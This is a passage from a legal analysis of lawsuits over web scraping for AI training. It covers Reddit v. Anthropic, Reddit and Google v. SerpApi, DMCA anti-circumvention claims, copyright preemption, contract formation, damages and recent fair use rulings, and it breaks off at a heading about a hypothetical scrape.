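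Section 1201 of the DMCA has large advantages for a platform built on other people's posts. Preemption is no obstacle, because the DMCA is federal law. The platform also does not need to own the posts, because the statute lets "any person injured" sue, and Engelmayer held that this covers more than copyright owners. He also accepted, at this stage, that Reddit had lost profits because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence. *Relitigating hiQ Labs and Scraping Through the Lens of DMCA 1201 Anti-Circumvention* (2026), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that plaintiffs may avoid the registration requirement that applies to many infringement suits and can sue the companies that supply the tools. Google's complaint against SerpApi sought statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, according to PPC Land, which could add up to an enormous sum against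 a company that sends billions of queries.

SerpApi mainly objected that a measure cannot control access to a page that anyone can read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents. The comparison answers the objection as a matter of ordinary English, since a barrier can control access without keeping everyone out. It is less convincing as a description of a public search page, where SearchGuard admits any stranger with a normal browser.

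Before the ruling, Mike Masnick argued in the Techdirt article that Reddit's theory would threaten search engines and archives, because an open web has to be open to software too. He also objected that Reddit was suing over posts that belong to its users. This objection resembles Judge Alsup's complaint about X Corp., but it has less force here. Alsup could hold that a state contract claim obstructed federal copyright policy, but Section 1201 is itself part of that policy, and Congress chose its wording about who may sue.

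SerpApi also argued that snippets in search results are too short to be copyrighted, and gave examples such as a date and a street address. Engelmayer agreed that names, titles and slogans get no protection, but thought it plausible that some of the longer excerpts were creative enough. This issue may matter more later in the case, when Reddit will have to identify the protected works.

Courts disagree on whether bypassing a barrier must be connected to copyright infringement to create liability. The Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard* that it need not be, so a company could be liable even if its copying afterwards was fair use. The Federal Circuit requires a connection. Engelmayer did not choose between the rules because he thought Reddit's allegations would satisfy either.

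A website does not create an access barrier under section 1201 just by asking bots to stay out. In December 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's section 1201 claim that OpenAI's crawler had ignored its robots.txt files. Stein compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign. A crawler can load the page without solving or supplying anything, so the file does not control access and ignoring it is not circumvention.

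That weakens any DMCA claim Reddit might bring against Anthropic over robots.txt alone, though Reddit says it had other technical defences. Robots.txt is much more useful to Reddit in a contract claim, because a request with no force under the DMCA could still bind a company that accepted the User Agreement. Reddit also had a tactical reason to leave the DMCA out of its complaint against Anthropic. A federal claim would have let Anthropic move the case to federal court without having to show complete preemption.

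### Google's own case against SerpApi

Google sued SerpApi over SearchGuard in the Northern District of California in December 2025, and has done much worse than Reddit. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), presented the suit as a defence of other people's copyrighted content. SerpApi's lawyers replied that Google had named its system SearchGuard, "not CopyrightGuard".

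On 20 July 2026, eleven days before Engelmayer's ruling, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed both of Google's DMCA claims. Google had described its results as compilations of public information, "often" accompanied by a Knowledge Panel box that "may contain some copyrighted content". She concluded that many results contain no copyrighted work, and that where a page has none, SearchGuard has no protected work to control access to. Google is not allowed to revive that part of its case.

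For pages with a copyrighted image in the Knowledge Panel, Google failed on a different requirement. A measure qualifies under section 1201 only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority. Google said it had licences to display the images but alleged nothing about their terms, and a licence to display an image does not necessarily include permission to control access to it. The judge let Google amend this part of its claim. She also rejected several of SerpApi's arguments and took the view, as Engelmayer later did, that a plaintiff need not own the copyright.

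Engelmayer explained that Reddit's case was different because Reddit had alleged that its agreement with Google restricts how Google may use Reddit content and requires protection against unauthorised access. Reddit's users had also given it broad rights over their posts. Pixel Envy's *SerpApi's Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails* quotes Ars Technica as reporting that Engelmayer thought it impractical to expect partners to rewrite their licences whenever one of them adopts a new security method, so general permission to protect the content was enough.

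This makes it fairly easy to infer a user's consent. On this reasoning, even someone who posts on Reddit and would welcome scrapers has authorised a barrier against them on another company's website. Engelmayer's position is defensible because users did grant Reddit broad powers that it could pass on, but few users can have had SearchGuard in mind.

Google then tried to supply the missing facts. Rijo (2026) reports in *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* that Google dropped its theories about Shopping and Maps results in its amended complaint of 10 August. Google relied instead on agreements with Reddit and two companies it did not name, and on its own Privacy Policy. In its motion to dismiss, SerpApi (2026) objected that Google had neither disclosed nor quoted any of the three agreements.

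Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's amended complaint against SerpApi on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Google had until 30 November to amend again or lose the case for good. According to Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026), Google still had to give details of the licences, the copyright owners and the particular content at issue. Schwartz also notes that the judge did not hold SerpApi's scraping lawful.

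Google's agreement with Reddit therefore helped Reddit in New York but was not enough for Google in California. The two rulings may differ only because of how much each plaintiff disclosed. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* advises businesses to state in their licences what partners may do with their data and what technology they may use to protect it. A platform that has done so has a much better DMCA claim than one that has only put up a CAPTCHA.

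### Earlier cases on websites' terms

The SerpApi cases did not involve a contract between the website and the scraper. Most of the older cases did, and courts seldom decided them on preemption.

A plaintiff can defeat a preemption defense and still lose its contract claim, as *Cvent v. Eventbrite* (2010) shows. Cvent ran an online directory of event venues and accused its competitor Eventbrite of scraping it. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that copyright law did not preempt the contract claim, but she dismissed it because Cvent had not plausibly alleged that Eventbrite agreed to its terms, which visitors could find only through an inconspicuous link at the bottom of the page. Reddit is better placed because it says it warned Anthropic directly.

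In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), 3Taps copied Craigslist's classified ads and offered them to other companies, including a site that showed flats for rent on a map. Craigslist sent 3Taps a letter demanding that it stop, then blocked its IP addresses, but 3Taps allegedly continued through other addresses. Judge Charles Breyer let the contract claim proceed.

For about three weeks in the summer of 2012, Craigslist had also asked people posting advertisements to confirm that it was the exclusive licensee of what they wrote, a step Reddit and X Corp. have avoided. Breyer held that Craigslist could sue for infringement of individual advertisements posted in that period, but not of those posted under its ordinary terms. A platform can thus get the right to sue for copying if it asks its users plainly enough for an exclusive license. Craigslist stopped asking after public criticism. The case settled,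 so no appeals court reviewed Breyer's rulings.

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* is the best-known scraping case, and people often cite it for more than it decided. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. In 2017 LinkedIn told it to stop, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The main question was whether hiQ would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, by continuing to visit public pages after LinkedIn had withdrawn permission. The Ninth Circuit concluded in 2019, and again in 2022, that hiQ probably would not, and upheld a preliminary order requiring LinkedIn to give it access.

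In discussing the public interest, the court warned that letting platforms decide who may collect data that they do not own and have themselves made public risked creating information monopolies. Judge Alsup later used that passage against X Corp., and it fits Reddit's business well. But the court rejected only one way of stopping scrapers. In the same opinion, it listed contract, trespass, copyright and unjust enrichment among the claims that a scraped website might still have.

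LinkedIn then relied on a breach of contract claim. In November 2022 Judge Edward Chen held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement, both by scraping and through contractors who made fake profiles. He left for trial whether LinkedIn had lost its right to complain about the scraping by tolerating it for years. The companies settled the next month, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on its scraping. The outcome is encouraging for Reddit, but it doesn't settle Anthropic's main defence, copyright preemption, because Chen's ruling did not depend on that issue.

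Judge Illston addressed preemption in *Yu v. ByteDance* (2023). Yintao Yu, a former engineering executive at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, said the company had fired him after he objected to its copying videos from Instagram and Snapchat. Illston's view that copyright law did not preempt his allegations about breaking those sites' terms supports Reddit's distinction between scraping and copying. But neither Instagram nor Snapchat was trying to enforce its terms, so she did not have to consider what a platform could recover for the value of its users' posts.

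The outcome of *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024) depended on the wording of a contract. Meta sued Bright Data for scraping Facebook and Instagram, whose terms prohibited automated collection. Meta could not show that Bright Data, which had held accounts on both services, had scraped them while logged in. Judge Chen read the terms as governing people's use of the services as account holders, so they did not cover a logged-out visitor who saw only public content. He granted Bright Data summary judgment on the contract claim, deciding it without a trial, and Meta dropped the rest of its case.

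*Meta* would not help a scraper whose target wrote broader terms than Facebook's, although scrapers sometimes describe the ruling as a general licence to collect public data. Reddit's User Agreement applies to anyone who accesses the site. Four months after *Meta*, Alsup reached a different result about the same scraper, holding that X Corp.'s terms still bound Bright Data after it closed its account. Anthropic could use *Meta* only if an earlier version of Reddit's agreement, in force during some of the alleged scraping, was written more like Facebook's.

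### Unjust enrichment claims over AI training

Courts have been much less receptive when copyright owners bring unjust enrichment claims over AI training. Ziff Davis, whose titles include CNET and Mashable, brought such a claim against OpenAI alongside its infringement claims. It argued that OpenAI had gone beyond copying by improperly using its articles to develop new technology. Stein disagreed in the same December 2025 opinion. He saw no real difference between claiming that someone used a work without permission and claiming that they reproduced it.

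That April, Stein had similarly dismissed newspapers' misappropriation claims against OpenAI and Microsoft as preempted. He also cited two earlier rulings from the Northern District of California, Judge Thompson's court. In *Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), the judge dismissed unjust enrichment and other claims by programmers whose code was used to train an AI system. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), another judge did the same with artists' claims over an image generator.

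These rulings weaken Reddit's argument that its restriction on commercial purpose is different in kind from copyright. If training a model is just another unauthorised use of text, a promise not to train on it looks a lot like a promise not to copy it. But Ziff Davis did not sue OpenAI for breach of contract, so Stein did not decide whether such a promise would have changed the outcome. Reddit also later relied on circumvention before Engelmayer to save its unjust enrichment claim, which Ziff Davis had not done.

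Losing the claim also hurt Ziff Davis less than it would hurt Reddit, because Ziff Davis owns its articles and could still sue for infringement.

### The rulings compared

| Case | Claim | Test used | Stage | Result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reddit v. Anthropic* (2026) | Contract, unjust enrichment, trespass, interference, unfair competition | Section 301 test, applied to complete preemption | Remand | Not preempted; case returned to state court | The judge found an extra element in every claim |
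| *Reddit v. SerpApi* (2026) | Unjust enrichment, unfair competition | Extra element | Motion to dismiss | Preempted | Both claims were essentially about copying |
| *Reddit v. SerpApi* (2026) | Civil conspiracy | Extra element | Motion to dismiss | Survived | The alleged agreement was to circumvent a barrier |
| *Reddit v. SerpApi* (2026) | DMCA | Section 1201 | Motion to dismiss | Mostly survived | Reddit described licence terms that authorised protection |
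| *Google v. SerpApi* (2026) | DMCA | Section 1201 | Two motions to dismiss | Dismissed both times, partly for good | Many results had no copyrighted content; Google did not adequately allege owners' authority for the rest |
| *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (2025) | Unjust enrichment | Extra element | Motion to dismiss | Preempted | The complaint was about unauthorised use of articles |
| *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) | State claims over copying and selling data | Conflict preemption | Motion to dismiss | Preempted | X Corp. sought mass control over posts it did not own |
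| *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024) | Contract | Contract interpretation | Summary judgment | Scraper won | The terms did not cover logged-out visitors |
| *Yu v. ByteDance* (2023) | A former executive's state claims | Section 301 test | After removal | Some preempted, others not | Some allegations concerned breaches of competitors' terms |
| *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022 contract ruling) | Contract | Breach of contract | Summary judgment | Platform won on breach; some defences left for trial | hiQ scraped and used fake profiles |
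| *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) | Contract | Extra element | Appeal from dismissal | Preempted | Genius sought control over copying |
| *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013) | Contract | Extra element | Motion to dismiss | Not preempted | The terms governed access to the site and its use |
| *Cvent v. Eventbrite* (2010) | Contract | Extra element, then contract formation | Motion to dismiss | Not preempted, but dismissed | Cvent did not plausibly allege agreement to its terms |

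## What the California court has been asked to decide

Once the case was back in state court, Anthropic no longer had to show that Reddit's claims were really federal. It could raise preemption as an ordinary defence and add the conflict argument, which could not support removal. Reddit has little basis to object, because its own motion to remand described conflict preemption as a defence to a state claim.

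MLex reported on 16 June 2026 that Anthropic had filed a demurrer in San Francisco Superior Court. Reddit filed its opposition on 17 July. Judge Harold E. Kahn heard argument for nearly two hours on 12 August, according to the Daily Journal. No report of a ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

### Equivalent to copyright, and in conflict with it

In its demurrer, as quoted by MLex, Anthropic describes Reddit as suing over "copying and training on user content". That description omits the visits to Reddit's servers, which Reddit puts at the centre of its case.

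Anthropic says the rights Reddit asserts are both equivalent to copyright and in conflict with it. It has to stress how much Reddit's right resembles an author's to show equivalence, but also how the two differ to show conflict: Reddit's right has no exception for fair use, and Reddit does not own most of the posts. Both descriptions can fit the same right, since a power to stop copying may be the same kind of right as copyright but lack its limits.

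Anthropic cannot argue that Congress left the states no room in this area. Reddit's motion cites *Foad Consulting v. Azzalino* (2001), in which the Ninth Circuit said the Copyright Act does not preempt the whole field.

Reddit's motion also argued that copyright law would give Anthropic no defence even outside the dispute over removal. One of its better authorities is the Eighth Circuit's decision in *National Car Rental v. Computer Associates* (1993). National had licensed software from Computer Associates to process its own data, and Computer Associates accused it of processing other companies' data too. The court held that a limit on how a customer uses a program is different in kind from copyright. Reddit can argue the same about a limit on training. The comparison is imperfect, because National could run the program for someone else without taking anything new, while a company has to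 copy posts before it can train on them.

Another case Reddit cites, *Craigslist v. Autoposterpro* (2009), supports its position less than it seems to. The federal court found no preemption partly because Craigslist's terms banned automated posting. Taking material from a website, as Anthropic's bots allegedly did, is much closer to what copyright law regulates than posting advertisements on one.

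At the August hearing, Reddit emphasized privacy. It argued that Anthropic had not only scraped posts but also violated Reddit's privacy policies and other obligations about how user data could be used, according to Miller (2026) in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*. Kahn questioned Anthropic's position intensively and seemed receptive to the privacy argument, but did not indicate how he would rule.

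His questions about privacy may matter more than most, because both federal judges left room for a privacy argument. Judge Thompson found an extra element in Reddit's privacy allegations, according to Loeb & Loeb, and Judge Alsup made an exception for privacy in his conflict preemption theory. Reddit can therefore use privacy against both of Anthropic's preemption arguments.

Reddit's promises to its users support some of its claims better than others. The interference claim rests directly on those promises, but the contract claim requires a promise by Anthropic. Reddit says that its User Agreement incorporates its Privacy Policy, so a visitor who accepts one accepts both. But a privacy policy mostly sets out what the platform will do with its users' information, and agreeing to it does not obviously commit a visitor to anything.

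Anthropic also demurs on the ground that Reddit has not alleged enough facts. A California judge has to accept the facts in a complaint but not its legal conclusions. This ground may threaten the trespass claim more than preemption does, because the claim has to meet the harm requirement in *Intel v. Hamidi* and Reddit's allegations of harm to its servers are brief. On preemption, Reddit can quote Anthropic's earlier acknowledgement that copyright law does not preempt the trespass claim, but it probably cannot hold Anthropic to it. California courts generally bind a party to an earlier position only if the party won with it, and Anthropic lost.

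### Which decisions Judge Kahn has to follow

Neither federal ruling binds Kahn. A state court does not have to follow Judge Thompson's reasoning on remand, and one federal trial judge's decision does not bind even other judges on the same court. The US Supreme Court has final authority on questions of federal law, but it has never decided whether the Copyright Act preempts a website's terms.

Under *Auto Equity Sales v. Superior Court* (California Supreme Court, 1962), Kahn must follow published decisions of the state's courts of appeal and may choose between them only where they conflict. He therefore has to apply *Kabehie*, under which a court examines what each promise in a contract forbids, or explain why Reddit's terms are different. *Kabehie* rules out one of Reddit's easier arguments, which relied on *Meridian v. Hardin* (2006), where a federal judge treated agreement and consideration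 as extra elements in themselves. By that reasoning every contract claim would survive preemption, but *Kabehie* held that some do not.

Federal decisions still carry weight. In *Etcheverry v. Tri-Ag Service* (2000), the California Supreme Court said state courts should hesitate to depart from lower federal decisions that are numerous and consistent, but must decide for themselves where those decisions are divided or lacking. The case concerned whether federal pesticide law preempted claims by walnut growers, and the court followed the federal majority in finding that it did. Five years later, the US Supreme Court rejected the majority's reading in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences*, so even a near-consensus among federal judges can be wrong.

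Federal courts have often ruled on how section 301 applies to contracts, but they disagree. The conflict theory rests mainly on Judge Alsup's orders in one case, so Kahn has to reach his own view on both issues.

Of the two federal rulings, Judge Thompson's is more relevant to the section 301 question because she considered the same complaint. Only Judge Alsup's ruling addresses conflict preemption, and he made it on a motion to dismiss, which is very similar to a demurrer.

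A California Supreme Court decision helps Reddit against the conflict theory. In *Quesada v. Herb Thyme Farms* (2015), a shopper accused a grower of selling conventionally grown herbs as organic, and the grower argued that her state claims would obstruct the federal system for certifying organic food. The court rejected that argument. It started from a presumption that Congress does not displace state law in areas the states have traditionally regulated, and it required proof that Congress had a particular purpose that the state claims would compromise.

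*Quesada* does not decide whether Reddit's claims are preempted, but it puts the burden on Anthropic and makes Alsup's theory harder to establish in California's state courts than it was in his own courtroom. Contract and tort are traditional state subjects, and a general wish to keep information circulating may be too vague a purpose to support preemption. Anthropic can fairly answer that copyright has been a federal subject since 1790 and that Congress was specific about who may exclude others from a work. The shopper's claims in *Quesada* also supported the federal definition of "organic", whereas Reddit's terms forbid copying that federal law may allow.

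### If all five claims survive

If the court overruled the demurrer, all of Reddit's claims would survive. On section 301, the ruling would be a second win for Judge Thompson's view, this time without the presumption against federal jurisdiction.

Whether a ruling for Reddit would also contradict Judge Alsup depends on Kahn's reasons. If he holds that a platform's terms do not obstruct copyright law even when the platform wants payment for posts it does not own, he would squarely reject the conflict theory, and the two lines of authority would then really disagree. If he holds instead that he cannot tell from the complaint whether Reddit is mainly protecting its users and servers or its licensing revenue, he would only postpone the question, and Anthropic could raise preemption again on a motion for summary judgment.

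California procedure also helps Reddit, because a demurrer generally cannot remove part of a claim, as a state appeals court held in *PH II v. Superior Court* (1995). Kahn therefore cannot easily do what Alsup did and split the contract claim into access and data parts. If the contract claim is sound as to the burden on Reddit's servers, all of it survives, including the demand for lost licensing revenue, unless Anthropic attacks that demand with a separate motion to strike. So Reddit could defeat the demurrer on the contract claim without any ruling on lost licensing revenue, which is most of the money at stake.

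Anthropic would then have to answer the complaint. It could also ask the state court of appeal to step in early by issuing a writ, but appeals courts grant few such requests.

If Reddit's claims survive the demurrer, Reddit would still have to prove what happened. In autumn 2026 the companies were also in dispute over discovery, the process by which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other. The court does not consider that evidence when ruling on the demurrer, but Reddit would need it for a trial. Reddit has its own audit logs, but only Anthropic's records are likely to show what its bots collected, which models used it, and where the Reddit comments in the 2021 paper came from. If the researchers took those comments from an archive compiled by someone else, using them would not in itself show that Anthropic had visited Reddit or accepted its terms.

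### If only some survive

A mixed result seems most likely, with unjust enrichment the claim most at risk of preemption. Judge Engelmayer found Reddit's New York unjust enrichment claim preempted in the SerpApi case (Loeb & Loeb, 2026), and the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim in *Best Carpet Values*. In its motion, Reddit cites *New Parent World v. True to Life Productions* (2024), where a federal judge in Arizona noted that such claims have survived when the plaintiff truly pleads them as an alternative to breach of contract. This is weak support, because pleading in the alternative explains why Reddit may make both claims at once but does not show what unjust enrichment requires beyond unauthorised use of the posts.

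The trespass claim could also fail because Reddit's complaint lacks supporting facts. Kahn would probably let Reddit amend it, since California judges usually allow a plaintiff to amend a complaint if there is a reasonable chance of fixing it. X Corp. saved its trespass claim by adding figures about the load on its servers.

Reddit's unfair competition claim needs only one valid theory to survive a demurrer. The theory that misappropriating content is unfair looks preempted, but the theory based on false statements does not.

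A judge who keeps the trespass and interference claims but dismisses unjust enrichment would be agreeing with much of what each federal judge said. Such a ruling would narrow the contrast between them, suggesting that they differed partly because of how they divided up the claims. Judge Thompson required only one extra element in each claim, while Judge Alsup separated access from copying.

### If conflict preemption defeats the contract claim

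Kahn could accept everything Judge Thompson wrote about section 301 and still dismiss the contract claim. The two federal rulings would then be consistent because they address different questions, and Judge Alsup's would determine the outcome.

This result is difficult to reach on a demurrer. The access part of X Corp.'s contract claim failed because X Corp. alleged no loss, not because of preemption, and Reddit has alleged a loss from higher server costs. Part of Reddit's contract claim therefore survives unless Kahn finds that allegation inadequate or thinks enforcing even the limits on access would obstruct copyright law. If part survives, the rest does too for now, under the rule in *PH II*.

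If the judge dismissed the contract claim with leave to amend, Reddit could rewrite it around server costs and deletion. That would give Reddit a better answer to the conflict argument but a much weaker claim to the licence fees it says Anthropic should have paid.

Jayaram, the intellectual property lawyer, told Bloomberg Government during the remand dispute that returning the case to state court could "embolden" platforms to sue AI companies there, and that a win for Anthropic could "narrow the tools" platforms use against scrapers. Kahn's ruling on the demurrer would have less formal effect than either prediction suggests, because a California trial court's decision is not precedent. Reddit could appeal immediately if he dismissed the whole case without leave to amend, but after a mixed ruling both companies would ordinarily have to wait for a final judgment. A published decision from the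 court of appeal would bind trial judges throughout California, but not the federal judges in the Northern District, who could continue to disagree about what the Copyright Act preempts.

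## Suing on platform terms compared with suing for copyright infringement

If Reddit's contract claim survives preemption, Reddit would have to prove three things to win damages. It would have to show that Anthropic agreed to the User Agreement, that Anthropic's bots broke it, and that the breach caused a loss a court can measure. Agreement and loss are the hard parts to prove. Reddit's evidence of agreement is strongest for visits after it warned Anthropic, but Anthropic may have collected much of the useful text before then.

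### When a visit counts as agreement

Courts readily enforce terms that a person accepted by clicking a button, but they are more doubtful about terms that a website merely posts. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a customer sued the bookseller for cancelling his order, and the company relied on an arbitration clause in terms linked from every page. The Ninth Circuit let him sue because a link, even one close to the buttons he had clicked, was not enough if nothing told him that using the site meant agreeing to the terms. A California appeals court took a similar approach in *Long v. Provide Commerce* (2016), a decision that binds the state's trial courts.

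Unlike those customers, Verio, an internet services company, knew the terms. Its software queried a database of domain-name owners every day to find sales leads, and each answer came with the terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit compared the company to a visitor who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and sees the price only on leaving. The visitor might avoid paying for the first apple by saying he hadn't seen the price, but not for the later ones. The decision does not bind a California court, but its facts are close to those in Reddit's case.

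The company that sends a bot can understand a platform's terms even though the bot cannot. California's electronic transactions statute also allows software agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Staying logged out therefore does not automatically protect a scraper, but without a recorded click, the platform loses its easiest proof and must show in some other way that the scraper knew of the terms.

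Bright Data objected in its case against X Corp. that contract law "enforces agreements, not one-sided demands", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Judge tosses X's contract claims against data scraping company*. A company that keeps scraping after a warning knows the website's terms but has hardly agreed to them. Under *Register.com*, however, someone who keeps taking a benefit while knowing its conditions accepts those conditions. That reasoning is strongest when the owner could have withheld the benefit. Reddit serves its pages to anyone with a browser, though it says it also limits requests and tries to detect bots.

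Reddit's allegations support four theories of notice. The broadest is that Anthropic accepted the terms each time it or its agents accessed the site. That theory, on its own, failed in *Nguyen*. Reddit also alleges that Anthropic or its agents "logged on", which would help a great deal if Reddit could tie an account to the scraping, because opening an account normally involves accepting the terms. Reddit does not identify a particular account in its motion to remand.

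The other two theories depend on what Anthropic knew. Its July 2024 statement that Reddit had been on its block list since mid-May suggests that it knew Reddit objected to crawling, but not that anyone at Anthropic had read the User Agreement. Reddit's direct warning is better evidence. According to Reddit, it told Anthropic that scraping violated the agreement, but Anthropic's bots kept visiting the site. However, a warning can bind a company only for later visits, so it cannot make scraping in 2021 a breach of terms that Anthropic did not know about at the time.

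California's time limits make this gap a bigger problem. A plaintiff generally has four years to sue on a written contract, three for trespass to chattels and two for interference with contract. Reddit sued in June 2025, so its contract claim can cover the training it alleges in December 2021, but that claim is the one that needs proof of notice. Its trespass claim probably cannot cover that training unless Reddit can justify the delay.

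### What the breach cost

Reddit should find breach easier to prove than damage. It has logs of visits it attributes to Anthropic's bots, and Anthropic's records should show what the bots kept. But the California Civil Code allows contract damages only where they are "clearly ascertainable in both their nature and origin".

Lost licence fees are the largest item, and to recover them Reddit would need evidence that Anthropic would otherwise have bought a licence. Its licences with other companies provide some evidence. Techdirt puts Google's licence at $60 million, which Reuters reported as an annual figure. Reddit disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years, in the prospectus for its 2024 share offering.

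But Reddit signed those licences in January 2024, so it would struggle to show that it lost a similar sale in 2021, when it had announced no comparable deal. The theory is much stronger for the later visits, because by then Reddit had a product, a price and, by its account, a prospective customer that refused to buy. Even so, Google paid for continuing access and deletion notices as well as text, so a court would have to reduce the figure for a company that got only copies.

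Server costs are a straightforward loss. Reddit pays content delivery networks by volume, so it can multiply the price by the amount of data Anthropic's bots requested, though the result may be small.

Scraping does undermine Reddit's privacy promises to its users, but that harm is hard to value in money. If a user deletes a post and Anthropic still has a copy, the injury is mostly the user's. Reddit's own loss would be something like users leaving or writing less candidly, and Reddit would have to show that Anthropic caused that loss, rather than everyone else who copies public posts. Because money cannot easily repair this kind of harm, it supports an injunction better than it supports damages.

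Reddit also wants punitive damages, which California does not allow for breach of contract. To get them, Reddit would have to win on its trespass or interference claim and clearly prove malice, oppression or fraud. The "tens of billions of dollars" in its complaint describes Anthropic's gain, not Reddit's loss, so it fits better with the unjust enrichment claim, which is the most at risk of preemption.

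A platform can avoid some of these problems by setting damages in advance. Since November 2024, X's terms have set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million in a day. California generally enforces such a clause between businesses unless it was unreasonable when they made the contract. The platform then doesn't have to prove its loss, but it must still prove that the scraper agreed to the terms.

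### Whether a lost licence fee is a copyright remedy

Copyright owners can recover a lost licence fee too, and courts often measure it by what a willing buyer would have paid for the use. Reddit's lost fee would be calculated in almost the same way.

Fair use makes the overlap stranger. To decide whether copying is fair, judges consider its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*, refused to count lost fees for AI training as market harm. Chhabria reasoned that the argument is circular, because an author loses a fee only if the law already requires the developer to pay one. In May 2025, however, the US Copyright Office had said that lost licences could count where a licensing market exists or is likely to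 develop.

Under those two rulings, a novelist with a registered copyright could not defeat fair use by pointing to the training fee she never received, yet Reddit, with only a non-exclusive licence, would recover the same kind of fee through its terms. Alsup's objection to X Corp.'s claims applies to that recovery too. The best reply is that the fee compensates Reddit for a broken promise, and people can promise to pay for things the law would otherwise let them have for free.

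If the bots had loaded every page and kept nothing, Reddit would still have paid to deliver the pages, and it could still claim a reasonable charge for access. But it would not have lost a training licence fee, because nobody buys a licence to train on text they haven't kept. The training fee therefore depends on copying, unlike the delivery costs, so it is the part of the case that Anthropic can most plausibly argue is a copyright claim in substance.

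An injunction raises the same problem. Ordering Anthropic to stop sending bots to Reddit enforces a limit on access, but ordering it to withdraw Claude would be closer to ordering the destruction of infringing copies, which the Copyright Act lets courts do to protect copyright owners.

### What an infringement suit requires

The users who wrote the posts can sue for infringement, but the owner of a US work must register it before suing, which contract law does not require. To claim statutory damages or lawyers' fees, the owner must usually have registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Hardly anyone registers a Reddit comment. The Copyright Office offers a group registration for short online texts, at $65 for up to 50 works by the same author, but each work must have at least 50 words, which rules out many comments, and all must have been published within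 three months of each other.

Registration matters so much because an owner who registers in time can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. An owner who registered too late can recover only actual losses and the infringer's profits from the work, which are next to nothing for a single Reddit comment.

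*Bartz* illustrates the effect those damages can have. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over its use of books to train Claude. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025), Alsup ruled that the training was fair use but let claims over pirated copies proceed toward trial. He also ruled that buying printed books and scanning them was fair use. The claims over pirated copies concerned a library of more than seven million books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites and kept whether or not it trained on them.

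The parties settled before trial. On 26 August, Alsup (2025) cancelled a hearing and paused proceedings before a special master, but kept the trial date in case the settlement "craters". The following month he preliminarily approved a settlement of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The settlement covered only books whose owners had registered them in time. Anthropic agreed to pay about four times the statutory minimum per book, even though it had won on the training claim.

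Reddit's bookshop analogy, from a motion it filed two months after the ruling, makes the same distinction between taking and training. But a pirated book is a poor comparison for a public post. Anthropic could have bought the books, and the pirate sites had no right to supply them, whereas Reddit supplied the posts from its own servers with its users' permission. The analogy is stronger if Anthropic's bots got past a block, but that is a complaint about access, which Reddit would want to bring rather than its users.

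### Fair use in late 2026

*Bartz* is a district court ruling of limited value to other developers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* depended on their own facts. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence of market harm. He thought that in many other cases, competition from large numbers of AI-written works could make training unlawful, an argument Alsup had rejected in *Bartz* two days earlier.

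The Third Circuit, the first appeals court to decide the question, ruled against the developer. On 29 September 2026, it affirmed Thomson Reuters' win over Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used material derived from the legal database Westlaw to build its own search tool, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The case concerned 2,243 headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw adds to court opinions. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) stresses that Ross had trained a system meant to compete with Westlaw.

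The decision's reach is uncertain. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the decision's reasoning threatens companies like Anthropic. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that headnotes are less creative than the works in the generative AI cases and that Ross competed more directly with its source.

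Anthropic is still defending its training in court. At a hearing on 30 October in the music publishers' case over song lyrics, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. No ruling on fair use had appeared by early December. In early November, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) described the law as unsettled, and that still seems right.

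Reddit users would have a difficult fair use case, mainly because market harm would be hard to show. It helps them that their posts are often creative and that developers typically copy them whole. But if people ask Claude a question instead of visiting Reddit, the lost traffic is Reddit's, and someone who wrote an old comment about bicycle repair was not selling it. The existing licences also pay Reddit. *Ross* helps the users only if a court sees the chatbot as a competitor to the posts themselves.

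### A hypothetical scrape of a million posts

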